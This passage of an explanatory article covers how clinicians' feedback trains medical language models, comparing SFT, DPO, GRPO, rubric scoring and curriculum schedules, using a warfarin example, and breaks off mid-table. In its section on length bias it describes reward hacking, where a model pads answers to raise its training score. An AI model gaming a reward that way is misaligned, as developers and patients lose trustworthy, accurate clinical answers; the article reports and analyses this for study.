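# Training medical language models on expert feedback: preference alignment and curriculum learning

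## How a doctor's feedback becomes a training signal

A medical language model is a program that answers health questions, drafts clinical notes or summarises patient records. Developers usually make one by training a general-purpose language model further on medical material. Clinicians can contribute to this training by reading the model's answers and recording which was better, what was wrong with an answer, or what a good one should have contained. An algorithm then uses this feedback to adjust the model. Developers hope this will make its clinical answers more accurate and thorough. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the feedback contains, who gives it, and how researchers measure the answers.

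### From predicting text to comparing answers

A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is in a text. It produces an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first stage of training, from an enormous body of books, articles and web pages. A model that has only been pretrained behaves little like an assistant, as Lambert (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that comes next. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the right name and then continued with fragments of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the further training, answered in two sentences. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A roadmap for medical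 large language models* that next-token prediction does not guarantee that a fluent continuation is true.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. For a medical model, these might be consultation transcripts or answers that doctors wrote for the purpose. SFT turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions in a suitable format and tone. But it trains the model token by token, without weighting tokens by their importance. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the training objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. In a sentence about a blood thinner, for example, writing "lowers" for "raises" could kill someone, but it changes only one word of the example answer, just as writing "haemorrhage" for "bleeding"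 does.

A second gap in SFT is that the model didn't write the example answers. Once training ends, it writes its own answers and makes its own mistakes. Many of these appear in no example, and SFT provides no signal that any of them are bad. Preference alignment fills this gap by making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. It trains on preference pairs, each made up of one question and two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected.

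Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to use such pairs. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train a reward model, which can score any answer. The summarising model then wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm shifted the summariser towards high-scoring text, with a penalty for moving too far from a frozen copy of its starting point (the reference model). People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. These models were small by today's standards and the subject was not medicine, but the result is good evidence that comparisons contain information that example answers lack. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the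 pairs without a separate reward model.

### Four things a doctor can do with an answer

Take an invented patient who writes: "I'm on warfarin for atrial fibrillation and urgent care just gave me trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urine infection. Is that OK?" Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow safe range, which doctors track with a blood test, the INR. This antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, and the danger of bleeding can rise within days. Suppose the model produces two drafts:

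- Draft A: "Some antibiotics interact with warfarin. Take both as prescribed and watch for bruising or black stools."
- Draft B: "This antibiotic strengthens warfarin and makes bleeding more likely. Call the prescriber or your warfarin clinic before the first dose. Watch for bruising or black stools, and have your INR checked in two weeks."

A doctor who ranks the drafts will put B first. This gives one preference pair, which trains the model to move from answers like A towards answers like B. The pair doesn't record why B was preferred, or that B contains a serious mistake, since two weeks is too long to wait for the blood test. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a pair need not be correct, only better than the other one. In some interfaces, raters also mark how much better it is on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

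Accepting or rejecting a single answer is closer to how a doctor works, and it judges the answer against an absolute standard instead of a relative one. Here the doctor rejects B, which gives the model a signal, missing from the ranking, that B is not good enough. But the rejection doesn't show where the fault is, so it penalizes the excellent advice to call the clinic as much as the late blood test. Because there is no second answer to the same question, developers also need either a training method designed for labels on single answers or a way to pair the answer with another one.

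Rewriting is more informative but takes more work. The doctor changes "in two weeks" to "three to five days after the first dose" and leaves the rest alone. Developers can use the corrected text as an example for SFT, or pair it with the original draft as a preference pair in which the answers differ only in the detail that needed correcting. Clinicians also produce such edits in their ordinary work, when they correct a draft before sending it. However, an edit doesn't record the doctor's reason for making it. If the same doctor also changes "black stools" to "dark, tarry stools", the record doesn't show that this change matters less than the one that prevents a haemorrhage.

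The last option is to correct the criteria instead of the answer. A rubric is a list of checkable criteria, specific to a question, by which an answer is scored. Language models can draft such lists cheaply. Suppose the draft rubric here included "advises an INR test". The doctor tightens it to name the interval and adds a penalty for telling the patient to stop warfarin unprompted:

| Criterion after the doctor's correction | Points | Draft A | Draft B |
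|---|---|---|---|
| States that this antibiotic strengthens warfarin and raises bleeding risk | +8 | no | yes |
| Advises contacting the prescriber or clinic before the first dose | +7 | no | yes |
| Advises an INR test three to five days after starting | +6 | no | no |
| Names warning signs of bleeding | +4 | yes | yes |
| Tells the patient to stop warfarin without medical advice | −8 | no | no |

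HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, uses this type of scoring. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and that an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total of the positive points, with negative results raised to zero. Draft A gets 4 out of 25, or 0.16, and Draft B gets 19 out of 25, or 0.76. Draft B would have scored 1.0 under the uncorrected rubric, so a single edit by the doctor changes the target for every answer the model writes to this question. This makes rubrics attractive but also risky, because a careless correction affects just as many answers as a careful one. The rubric also has a gap. An answer could meet all the positive criteria and also tell the patient to double the antibiotic, and no criterion would penalize it.

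In practice, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) checks thousands of answers against each criterion. A doctor's feedback therefore usually passes through another model before it reaches the one being trained.

### Clinicians, lay users and other models

Human feedback comes from people with very different levels of knowledge. Much of the feedback behind general chatbots comes from crowd workers. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, cite experiments in which raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. This is a serious problem in medicine. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had four physicians judge the accuracy of 150 AI answers to real patient questions, then showed a selection of them to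 lay people alongside doctors' answers. Participants could not tell the sources apart, guessing correctly about half the time. They rated the answers that physicians had marked as low in accuracy about as highly as the doctors' own, and many said they would follow the advice. The study used early models, and current ones make fewer such errors, but the finding is about how lay readers judge answers. A patient's thumbs-up shows that an answer was clear and reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the answer was correct.

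Lay people and professionals can disagree about which answer is more helpful. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study in which lay people found ChatGPT's answers to sleep questions more helpful than those of sleep specialists, while professionals preferred the specialists' answers.

Clinicians' ratings can also be unreliable. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, clinicians rated a set of model answers for completeness, and their agreement was only 0.021 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly chance. Agreement may have been low partly because most ratings were favourable, which left little real difference to agree about. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat one doctor's label as the truth.

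Lambert estimates that a comparison costs a dollar or more from a person, sometimes over ten dollars, and less than a cent from a model. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while model data is consistent but biased. Random disagreement between doctors tends to average out as labels accumulate. But if a judging model wrongly accepts a two-week interval for the INR test, it will do so every time, and collecting more labels will reinforce the error in the model being trained. LLM judges also tend to rate their own answers above those of other models.

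A model may improve because experts contributed something it lacked, because another model's feedback was good enough, or because the training method makes better use of whatever labels it receives. A study can attribute an improvement to one of these causes only if its comparison holds the other two fixed.

The order of training examples is another separate choice. A curriculum is a schedule that presents them in a planned order, usually from easy to hard, without changing the examples or their labels.

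### Measuring accuracy and depth

Accuracy is whether the medical content is correct. Depth is how thoroughly an answer covers the relevant clinical points, explains its reasoning and gives specifics. Researchers use five main measures, but none fully captures both.

Multiple-choice exam questions are the simplest test to mark because each has one right option, which a computer can check. For years they were the standard way to compare models, but they no longer separate the best ones. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten current systems 319 multiple-choice questions on clinical guidelines, and every system got at least 311 right. On open-ended questions built from real laboratory reports, the same systems earned between 18% and 45% of the available points. Knowing a guideline is clearly different from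 using it on a patient, but difficulty does not explain the whole drop. The two parts also differ in format and marking, and some criteria required the answer to name a supporting source, which the prompt had not requested.

Scoring an output by its agreement with a reference text suits summaries and clinical notes. Measures such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words and phrases that the output shares with a human-written reference. Sha and colleagues stress that an output with high overlap can still be factually wrong or leave out something that matters for safety. In the warfarin case, confusing "in two weeks" with "in three days" would barely lower the overlap score.

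Rubric coverage comes closer to measuring depth, because it counts how many of the relevant points an answer contains. The best-known example is HealthBench, which has 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Coverage can also show where an answer is incomplete. In Zhao and colleagues' laboratory cases, systems earned 77% of the points for identifying the relevant findings but only 16% for recommending next steps. The study's LLM judge agreed with the majority of three physicians about as well as individual physicians agreed with their colleagues (0.930 against 0.904, where 1 is perfect). Both agreement figures were lower for criteria about applying evidence to the particular patient, where depth matters most.

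Groundedness is how well the material given to the model supports the statements in its output. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate it separately from coverage, which is useful because a summary can be perfectly grounded and still dangerous if it reports one true detail from a patient's record but omits that the patient takes warfarin.

Clinicians' ratings can also cover things that a checklist leaves out. In *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three blinded raters to score 150 answers about visual field loss on accuracy, logic, coherence, safety and accessibility. Unlike the clinicians in the emergency care study, these raters agreed well with one another, perhaps because they worked from detailed descriptions of each score. Scores on the five qualities correlated only weakly, so a single overall rating would have hidden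 the differences between them.

### Why longer is not deeper

Length affects nearly all of these measures. When Zhao and colleagues prompted two models to write longer answers, scores rose by 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters. Some of that gain is real, since a fuller answer can cover more. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) helps to separate the effect of coverage from that of length. Within any one question, all six LLM judges scored longer answers higher. Yet a model whose answers were 2.3 times as long as another's scored no better on average (0.868 against 0.875). The judges rewarded criteria met rather than length itself, but longer answers tended to meet more criteria when the writing style stayed the same.

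Expert ratings in the study by Li and colleagues follow a similar pattern. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol wrote the shortest answers, at 569 characters on average, and had the highest median rating for accuracy. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote answers more than twice as long and had the lowest median rating. Five models are too few to conclude that brevity helps, and other studies that Li and colleagues cite found that raters favoured longer answers. In one of them, the difference in ratings between a language model and human therapists disappeared after the researchers controlled for length.

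This bias affects training as well as measurement. If raters prefer long answers, the reward model learns to score them higher, and the model being trained can raise its score by padding. This is reward hacking, which means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure. In the largest model that Stiennon and colleagues trained, length accounted for about a third of the advantage of feedback over imitation.

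One remedy is to subtract points for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) does this on the hard portion of HealthBench, where answers above 2,000 characters lose points and shorter ones gain points. KMed-31B, a medical model, averaged about 4,100 characters per answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 1,700. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41. The reported lengths imply that KMed-31B was about three points ahead before the adjustment.

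## What the mathematics predicts about preferences and ordering

A doctor's ranking of the two warfarin drafts affects a model only through a formula, which determines how much each pair changes the model, how much of the doctor's judgement is preserved, and what effect a wrong label has. For preference pairs, the formula is usually DPO. For scores, such as those from a rubric, it is often group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. The two formulas lead to different predictions about which examples teach the model most, and therefore about whether a curriculum should help.

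### How DPO turns a ranking into a loss

DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has one hidden quality score, the reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring Draft B to Draft A depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a doctor prefers the first answer. That probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3. The model treats disagreement between doctors as random error around a shared scale. If cardiologists and family doctors consistently want different things from an answer, the model cannot represent this difference, and training produces a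 compromise between them.

RLHF fits a reward model to such comparisons and then trains the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over the answers it writes:

r(y) − β × ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and p₀(y) is the probability under the reference model. The logarithm of their ratio, or log-ratio, is positive when training has made the answer more likely and negative when it has made it less likely. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

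Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the fact that this problem has an exact solution. The best possible model, q, takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward:

q(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why q is the best model, solve this equation for the reward:

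r(y) = β × ln(q(y) / p₀(y)) + β × ln Z

Substituting this expression into the RLHF objective gives β × ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and q. The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so q maximizes the objective.

Suppose the reference model could write only the two warfarin drafts, A 80% of the time and B 20%, and that B's reward is higher by 0.2. With β at 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of B over A by e², about 7.4, which raises B's share to 65%. With β at 1, B's share would rise only to 23%. Z is easy to compute here because it sums over only two answers. A real model can write too many answers to list, so Z can't be computed in practice.

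But Z is the same for both answers to a question, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so β × ln Z cancels. In the example with β at 0.1, B's log-ratio is 1.18 and A's is −0.82. The difference is 2, and multiplying by 0.1 recovers the reward gap of 0.2 without Z. DPO therefore puts the model in training in the place of q and fits it directly to the doctors' rankings:

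margin = β × [log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer]

loss = −ln σ(margin)

The loss is small when the model assigns more probability to the preferred answer, and less to the rejected one, than it did at the start of training. No separate reward model is needed, because the log-ratio serves as the reward.

### What a single pair does to the model

Training follows the slope of the loss, its gradient. For one pair, each step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength of β × σ(−margin). The factor σ(−margin) is the pair's weight. With β at 0.1, it behaves as follows:

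| State of the model | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Agrees with the doctor | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| Disagrees with the doctor | −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Both answers now less likely | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |

A log-ratio of +2 means the preferred answer has become about 7.4 times as likely as it was, and −1 means the rejected answer has fallen to 37% of its former probability. A pair's weight drops slightly once the model agrees with the doctor and rises when it disagrees, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong.

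Giving more weight to pairs that the model ranks contrary to their labels is sensible as long as the labels are right. Suppose a tired doctor clicks the wrong draft. As the model learns from the other pairs that early blood tests are better, its margin on the mislabelled pair becomes more negative and the pair's weight rises. At a margin of −3 the weight is 0.95, while a correctly labelled pair with a margin of +3 has a weight of 0.05. The weight depends only on the margin, so a mislabelled pair gets the same weight as a correctly labelled pair with the same margin that the model has yet to learn.

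Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has log-ratios of 0, a margin of 0, a weight of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693, whether it is trivial or subtle. Sorting pairs by difficulty before the first step therefore requires a different measure.

The last row of the table shows a less obvious problem. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, it can fall while both answers become less likely and other answers gain the lost probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and produced it in models with up to 8 billion parameters. In a simple test with one question and one-word answers, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a more realistic test, they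 trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. These models are old and the one-word case is extreme, but the cause is the loss itself, and newer models trained with plain DPO use the same loss.

### GRPO and the question that teaches nothing

GRPO needs a score for each answer instead of a ranking. Its source, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), presents it as a cheaper form of an earlier reinforcement learning method, PPO, which trains a second model of similar size to predict what score an answer should expect. GRPO replaces that prediction with an average. The model writes several answers to one question, a reward model or LLM judge scores them, and each answer receives an advantage:

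advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, again with a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model.

If four answers have rubric scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The exact values depend on the divisor used for the standard deviation, a convention that *OR Else* (2026) also mentions. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by four gives ±1.41, and dividing by three, as statistics packages often do, gives ±1.22. The two middle answers have no effect on the model through their scores because those scores are exactly average.

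If all four answers score 0.4, the numerator of every advantage is zero. To avoid dividing zero by zero, implementations either set the advantages to zero or add a tiny constant to the denominator, which also makes them zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that whenever all the answers score the same, whether perfect or poor, the reward part of the update is zero and only the KL penalty remains.

This explains how a doctor's correction to a rubric can create a training signal where there was none. Suppose the model writes four versions of Draft B, two advising an INR blood test after two weeks and two advising one after three to five days. Under the uncorrected criterion, "advises an INR test", all four score 1.0 and every advantage is zero. Under the corrected criterion, the two versions with the later test score 0.76 and get an advantage of −1, while the other two score 1.0 and get +1. But if all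 four answers meet every criterion and one also advises doubling the antibiotic, which the rubric doesn't penalize, the advantages are zero again and training doesn't discourage that advice.

For rewards that are either right or wrong, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers. With eight answers, an even split gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and a single right answer gives 0.33. A unanimous group gives 0, so it produces no update. Unanimous groups are common when a question is very easy or very hard for the model. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, about two in three groups of eight are unanimous, compared with fewer than one in a hundred if it succeeds half the time. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates,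 Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Larger groups help, but hard questions need many more answers. To get 95% of the signal available from a very large group, a question with a 50% success rate needs 11 answers and one with a 5% success rate needs 69.

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) gives a different argument for preferring questions of medium difficulty, showing that the update is largest where scores within a group vary most. This supports choosing questions near the edge of the model's ability, which is not quite the same as starting with easy ones. The two approaches can look alike in practice because the edge moves as the model improves. The model may fail a question every time in the first week and answer it correctly about half the time in the third, so a schedule that always picks questions with a success rate near half will gradually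 move from easier questions to harder ones.

The result doesn't fully carry over to rubrics. Graded scores make exact ties rarer, but dividing by the standard deviation stretches any spread, however small, to the same scale. Scores of 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42 give the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Worse, the spread may come from the judge's mistakes. If the model writes four equally good warfarin answers and the LLM judge overlooks the bleeding signs in one of them, the scores are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.84. The answer scored 0.84 gets an advantage of −1.73, larger in magnitude than any in the first example, for an error it doesn't contain.

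A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, so that small spreads produce small updates. It also addresses a bias towards length in standard GRPO, which averages each answer's update over its tokens and so dilutes the penalty on long bad answers. This bias is a problem for medical developers who want depth without padding.

### Rating the difficulty of a pair

Researchers rate the difficulty of a preference pair in three main ways, which measure quite different things.

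The most common measure of a pair's difficulty is the score gap between its two answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this gap as the preferred answer's rating minus the rejected answer's rating, so a large gap means an easy pair. The gap can be calculated directly if the dataset already contains ratings. Otherwise, a reward model or LLM judge can supply them. In the two general-purpose datasets that Pang and colleagues examined, both rated by language models, about half the pairs had a gap below 1 point, so hard pairs are a large part of the data by this measure.

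Another approach rates only the question. Some researchers use the length of the prompt. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) sample several answers to each question from the reference model, compute each answer's perplexity (how improbable its wording is, per token, under a separate language model), and use the standard deviation as the score. Questions that permit many different kinds of answer score high. The ranking correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of complexity on 500 prompts. But variety of wording is a questionable measure of clinical difficulty. "How can I sleep better?" has many possible answers and is easy to answer safely, while a question about a paediatric drug dose may have one short answer that few models get right.

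The third measure is the model's own loss on the pair. It shows which pairs are hard for this particular model, but it is 0.693 for every pair at the start of training. Developers avoid this problem by training a model on some of the pairs and measuring its loss on others, which requires an additional training run. A high loss can also mean that the pair is mislabelled.

Li, Geng and colleagues found that a question's complexity was only weakly correlated (0.12) with the gap between its answers' scores in UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated answers. A model trained with ordinary DPO had a win rate against the model it started from that was 22.2 percentage points lower on complex questions with close answer scores than on simple questions with clearly different scores.

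Most schedules follow directly from these measures. The simplest sorts all pairs once by score gap and presents them in that order. Others divide the pairs into groups and train on one group at a time. Li, Geng and colleagues arrange pairs in a grid of three levels of question complexity by three levels of score gap, and compare four fixed paths through it with a self-paced schedule, in which the model's progress determines which cells come next. They also replace the reference model with the current one when the two have drifted too far apart. By the formula, this also resets every log-ratio to 0 and every weight to 0.5, so at the start of the new stage the weights no longer reflect which pairs the model had already learned.

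### The case for easy first, and where it is weak

At the first step, DPO gives every pair the same weight, including the mislabelled ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 5 labels in 100 are wrong when the true rewards differ by 3, and about 43 in 100 when they differ by 0.3. A wrong label pushes the model in the opposite direction to a right one, so 100 wide-gap pairs have the net effect of about 90 correct labels, and 100 narrow-gap pairs that of about 14. Starting with wide-gap pairs therefore gives the model a reliable direction early. By the time it reaches the narrow-gap pairs, its own reward margins differ from pair to pair, so DPO no longer weights them all equally.

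In a related argument, Li, Geng and colleagues split the variance of the gradient into a part from the direction of each update and a part from the weights. They link the first to complex questions and the second to close answers. Their measurements give the first link some support, since variance was roughly three times as high for the most complex questions as for the simplest. Their account of the second is hard to accept because the formula gives a weight near 0.5 for any margin near zero, whereas they say the weights swing between 0 and 1 there. Weights approach 0 or 1 only when margins are large. Close pairs may well make training noisy, but unreliable labels would explain that better than unstable weights.

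Selecting pairs by score gap does seem to matter. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), a study of general instruction-following, trained models on sets of 5,000 pairs with gaps of at least 3, exactly 2 and exactly 1. The models scored 83.2, 82.9 and 80.9 respectively on one benchmark. The study attributes the difference to judging errors, which are less likely to reverse the ranking of two answers when the gap between them is wide. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that training on narrow gaps worked poorly, but that pairing answers two standard deviations above and below the average score usually worked better than pairing the very best answer with the very worst.

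None of this is evidence about order, however. The total DPO loss is a sum over pairs, so its minimum does not depend on their order. Order can matter only because real training stops after a pass or two and can reach different solutions depending on the path it takes. Step size is also a confound, because developers commonly reduce it during a run, so an easy-to-hard schedule presents the hard pairs when each one can change the model least. Part of any benefit could therefore come from reducing the hard pairs' influence, which a developer could also do by filtering or down-weighting them and training in random order.

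The more serious weakness, at least for medicine, is that a pair with a small score gap can still have a reliable label. In the warfarin case, Draft A (0.16) and Draft B (0.76) have a rubric gap of 0.60, while Draft B and the doctor's corrected version (1.0) have a gap of 0.24. By the score-gap measure the second pair is harder, and a strict filter would discard it. Yet that pair isolates the late blood test, the one serious error in an otherwise good answer, and the doctor who corrected it had no doubt about which version was better. The Bradley–Terry arithmetic treats small gaps as near coin flips because it equates the gap with the reliability of the label. In clinical work, two answers may differ by only one number, but every competent doctor would agree on which is better.

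Repeated labels can separate pairs like this from pairs where the doctor just guessed, but a score gap can't. If five doctors label a pair and all choose the same answer, the small gap is real and the pair belongs in training. If they split three to two, the gap is close to noise. Wide gaps from an LLM judge are also somewhat suspect, because a judge biased towards long answers will produce wide gaps in the wrong direction, and a curriculum that starts with the widest gaps will then teach those errors first.

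Pang and colleagues suggest a way to keep the doubtful pairs while limiting the harm they do. They found that narrow-gap pairs hurt when trained with DPO but helped when the model imitated the preferred answer through SFT. Their method trains on the easier pairs with DPO, from wide gap to narrow, and then switches to SFT for the rest. This makes sense if both answers in a close pair are decent, since imitating either does little damage even when the label is wrong. It makes less sense for the blood test pair, where the model needs to learn the contrast between the two intervals, because SFT trains only on the preferred answer.

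### When the doctor edits instead of ranking

An edited answer and its original share most of their words, which helps DPO focus on the edit. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. In Draft B, the doctor changes only the final words, "in two weeks". Every earlier token is identical in both versions and has identical context, so its contribution to the gradient cancels exactly, and the whole update comes from the interval. If the edit comes earlier, the shared words after it have slightly different contexts and cancel only in part. Between two independently written answers almost nothing cancels, so the model learns from differences in length, layout and tone as well as medical content.

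*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) turns this intuition into a score, which is the reward gap between two answers divided by a measure of how much they differ in wording and probability. Across many training sets for small general-purpose models, the score correlated at 0.59 with improvement after DPO, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. By this standard, an answer and a short edit of it that corrects an important error form a nearly ideal pair, even though their modest rubric gap would make the pair look difficult in a curriculum.

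Work on medical models that read images as well as text suggests the same. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) examined the common shortcut of using a dataset's reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own output as the rejected one. The references were shorter and more structured, and DPO taught the model to copy that style. The model got better at telling preferred from rejected answers but hardly more accurate about the images. The researchers then had language models, rather than clinicians, edit answers to create pairs that differed only in the clinically wrong words, and applied the reward to those words alone. This approach beat ordinary DPO on average, but it depended heavily on the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the score for chest X-ray reports fell from 80.7 to 58.4,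 presumably because a reward on a few words does not constrain the rest of the text.

Likelihood displacement is the counterargument. Razin and colleagues show in theory that the more similar two answers are, the more DPO tends to lower the probability of the preferred one as well as the rejected one. That would make edits the riskiest pairs. But the similarity that matters is in the model's internal representations, and measures based on shared words did not identify the harmful pairs in their experiments. The many words shared by an original answer and its edited version are therefore a reason to check the pair, but they don't prove it will cause harm. Developers can check during training whether the corrected answers are becoming more likely. They can also add an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the corrected text, although Razin and colleagues found that filtering out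 the most similar pairs worked better.

The Bradley–Terry model describes a rater choosing between two finished answers, so it may not fit edits. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which it does. People must edit worse answers into better ones more often than the reverse, in proportion to how much more likely an ideal model would be to write the better one. Correcting a dangerous interval plausibly meets this condition, but changing "black stools" to "dark, tarry stools" may not if a colleague would be just as likely to change it back.

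The same study uses edits for SFT, as preference pairs, and as a penalty measured by how much the user had to change. In theory, SFT works well if people fix everything. If they fix only the worst fault, the model learns to copy the faults they left, and no amount of extra data removes that error. For a preference pair, the edited version only has to be better than the original, but the pairs must cover the kinds of answer the trained model will write.

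Experiments with simulated users only partly confirmed this. When the edits were incomplete, DPO left less to correct in summaries than SFT did (an average edit distance of 0.83 against 0.93). When they were complete, SFT did much better (0.54 against 1.08), and DPO was worse than no training (0.95). On emails, DPO did better in both cases. A combined loss did best on summaries, at 0.21 with complete edits and 0.36 with incomplete ones. Busy clinicians probably make incomplete edits more often than complete ones, but a language model simulated both kinds of user in these experiments.

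DPO trained only on doctors' edits learns from the faults they correct but not from the drafts they approve unchanged. An unchanged draft produces a pair of identical texts, whose gradients cancel. SFT can still learn from such a draft, and its edit cost of zero is also informative.

### Fitting graded judgements into pairs

Clinical feedback often grades answers as dangerous, incomplete, acceptable or excellent, but a preference pair records only which of two answers is better. For *IIMedGPT*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2025) had doctors and medical postgraduates judge answers on safety, professionalism and fluency, in that order of importance, then trained the model with the DPO loss on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The loss does not distinguish a pair decided by a lethal dose from one decided by a friendlier tone, so both start with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5.

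Ranking several answers and using several raters can recover some of the lost information. A full ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and the best answer wins three of them. If 80% of doctors prefer B to A, the loss is lowest when the margin is 1.39, because σ(1.39) is 0.8. A 60% majority gives a margin of 0.41. But these margins measure agreement among doctors rather than the severity of an error. Every doctor might prefer a version that corrects a misspelt drug name, while a panel could split over a dose that would harm one patient in fifty. Votes alone would then produce a larger margin for the spelling correction than for the dose.

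Developers can make the loss reflect severity again by multiplying each pair's loss by a clinical importance score, or by requiring a wider margin for serious errors. If a dangerous answer must trail by an additional 1.0, the pair with a margin of 0.3 in the earlier table has a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.43, and the model learns from it for longer. Pairs that doctors judge equal need a different change, since ordinary DPO requires one answer to be preferred. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) is one attempt to handle them. All these changes require someone to record the grade when labeling the pair, because it can't be recovered from the pair afterwards.

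Comparing answers can show which is better, but not whether any of them is good enough. Adding the same amount to the reward of both answers leaves the Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, so training is identical whether B is excellent and A is good, or B is harmful and A is worse. Rubric scores have the same limitation when used in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean. If four unsafe answers score 0.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the least bad one still receives an advantage of +1.41, and training makes it more likely. To teach a model that none of its answers is good enough, developers need a signal from outside the comparison, such as a corrected answer for SFT or separate accept and reject labels for a method like KTO.

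## Controlled comparisons with plain fine-tuning

DPO learns from the rejected answer in a pair, which SFT does not use. To find out whether this improves a model's clinical work, researchers can train it on example answers, continue training a copy with DPO, and test both on new cases. The medical studies closest to this design used small models, of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their preference data rarely came from clinicians comparing the model's own answers.

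### Two models and four clinical tasks

Savage, Ma and colleagues ran this experiment in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2025), using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, two open models far weaker than current systems. For each task, they applied SFT, kept the version that did best on a small development set, and trained it further with DPO. They then compared the original, SFT and DPO models on separate test cases.

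| Task | Training and test cases | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: urinary infection, or only white cells in the urine | 300 and 200 | Physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis | Match with the physician |
| Clinical reasoning: licensing-exam questions without the options | 4,095 and 410 | Exam's correct answer | A random wrong option | Two physicians, and a third if they disagreed |
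| Summarization: a discharge note in two or three sentences | 4,500 and 300 | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary | GPT-4, from 1 to 5 |
| Triage: how urgent a patient's message is, and whether a physician or medical assistant should reply | 1,300 and 200 | One physician's label | The other label | Match with the same physician |

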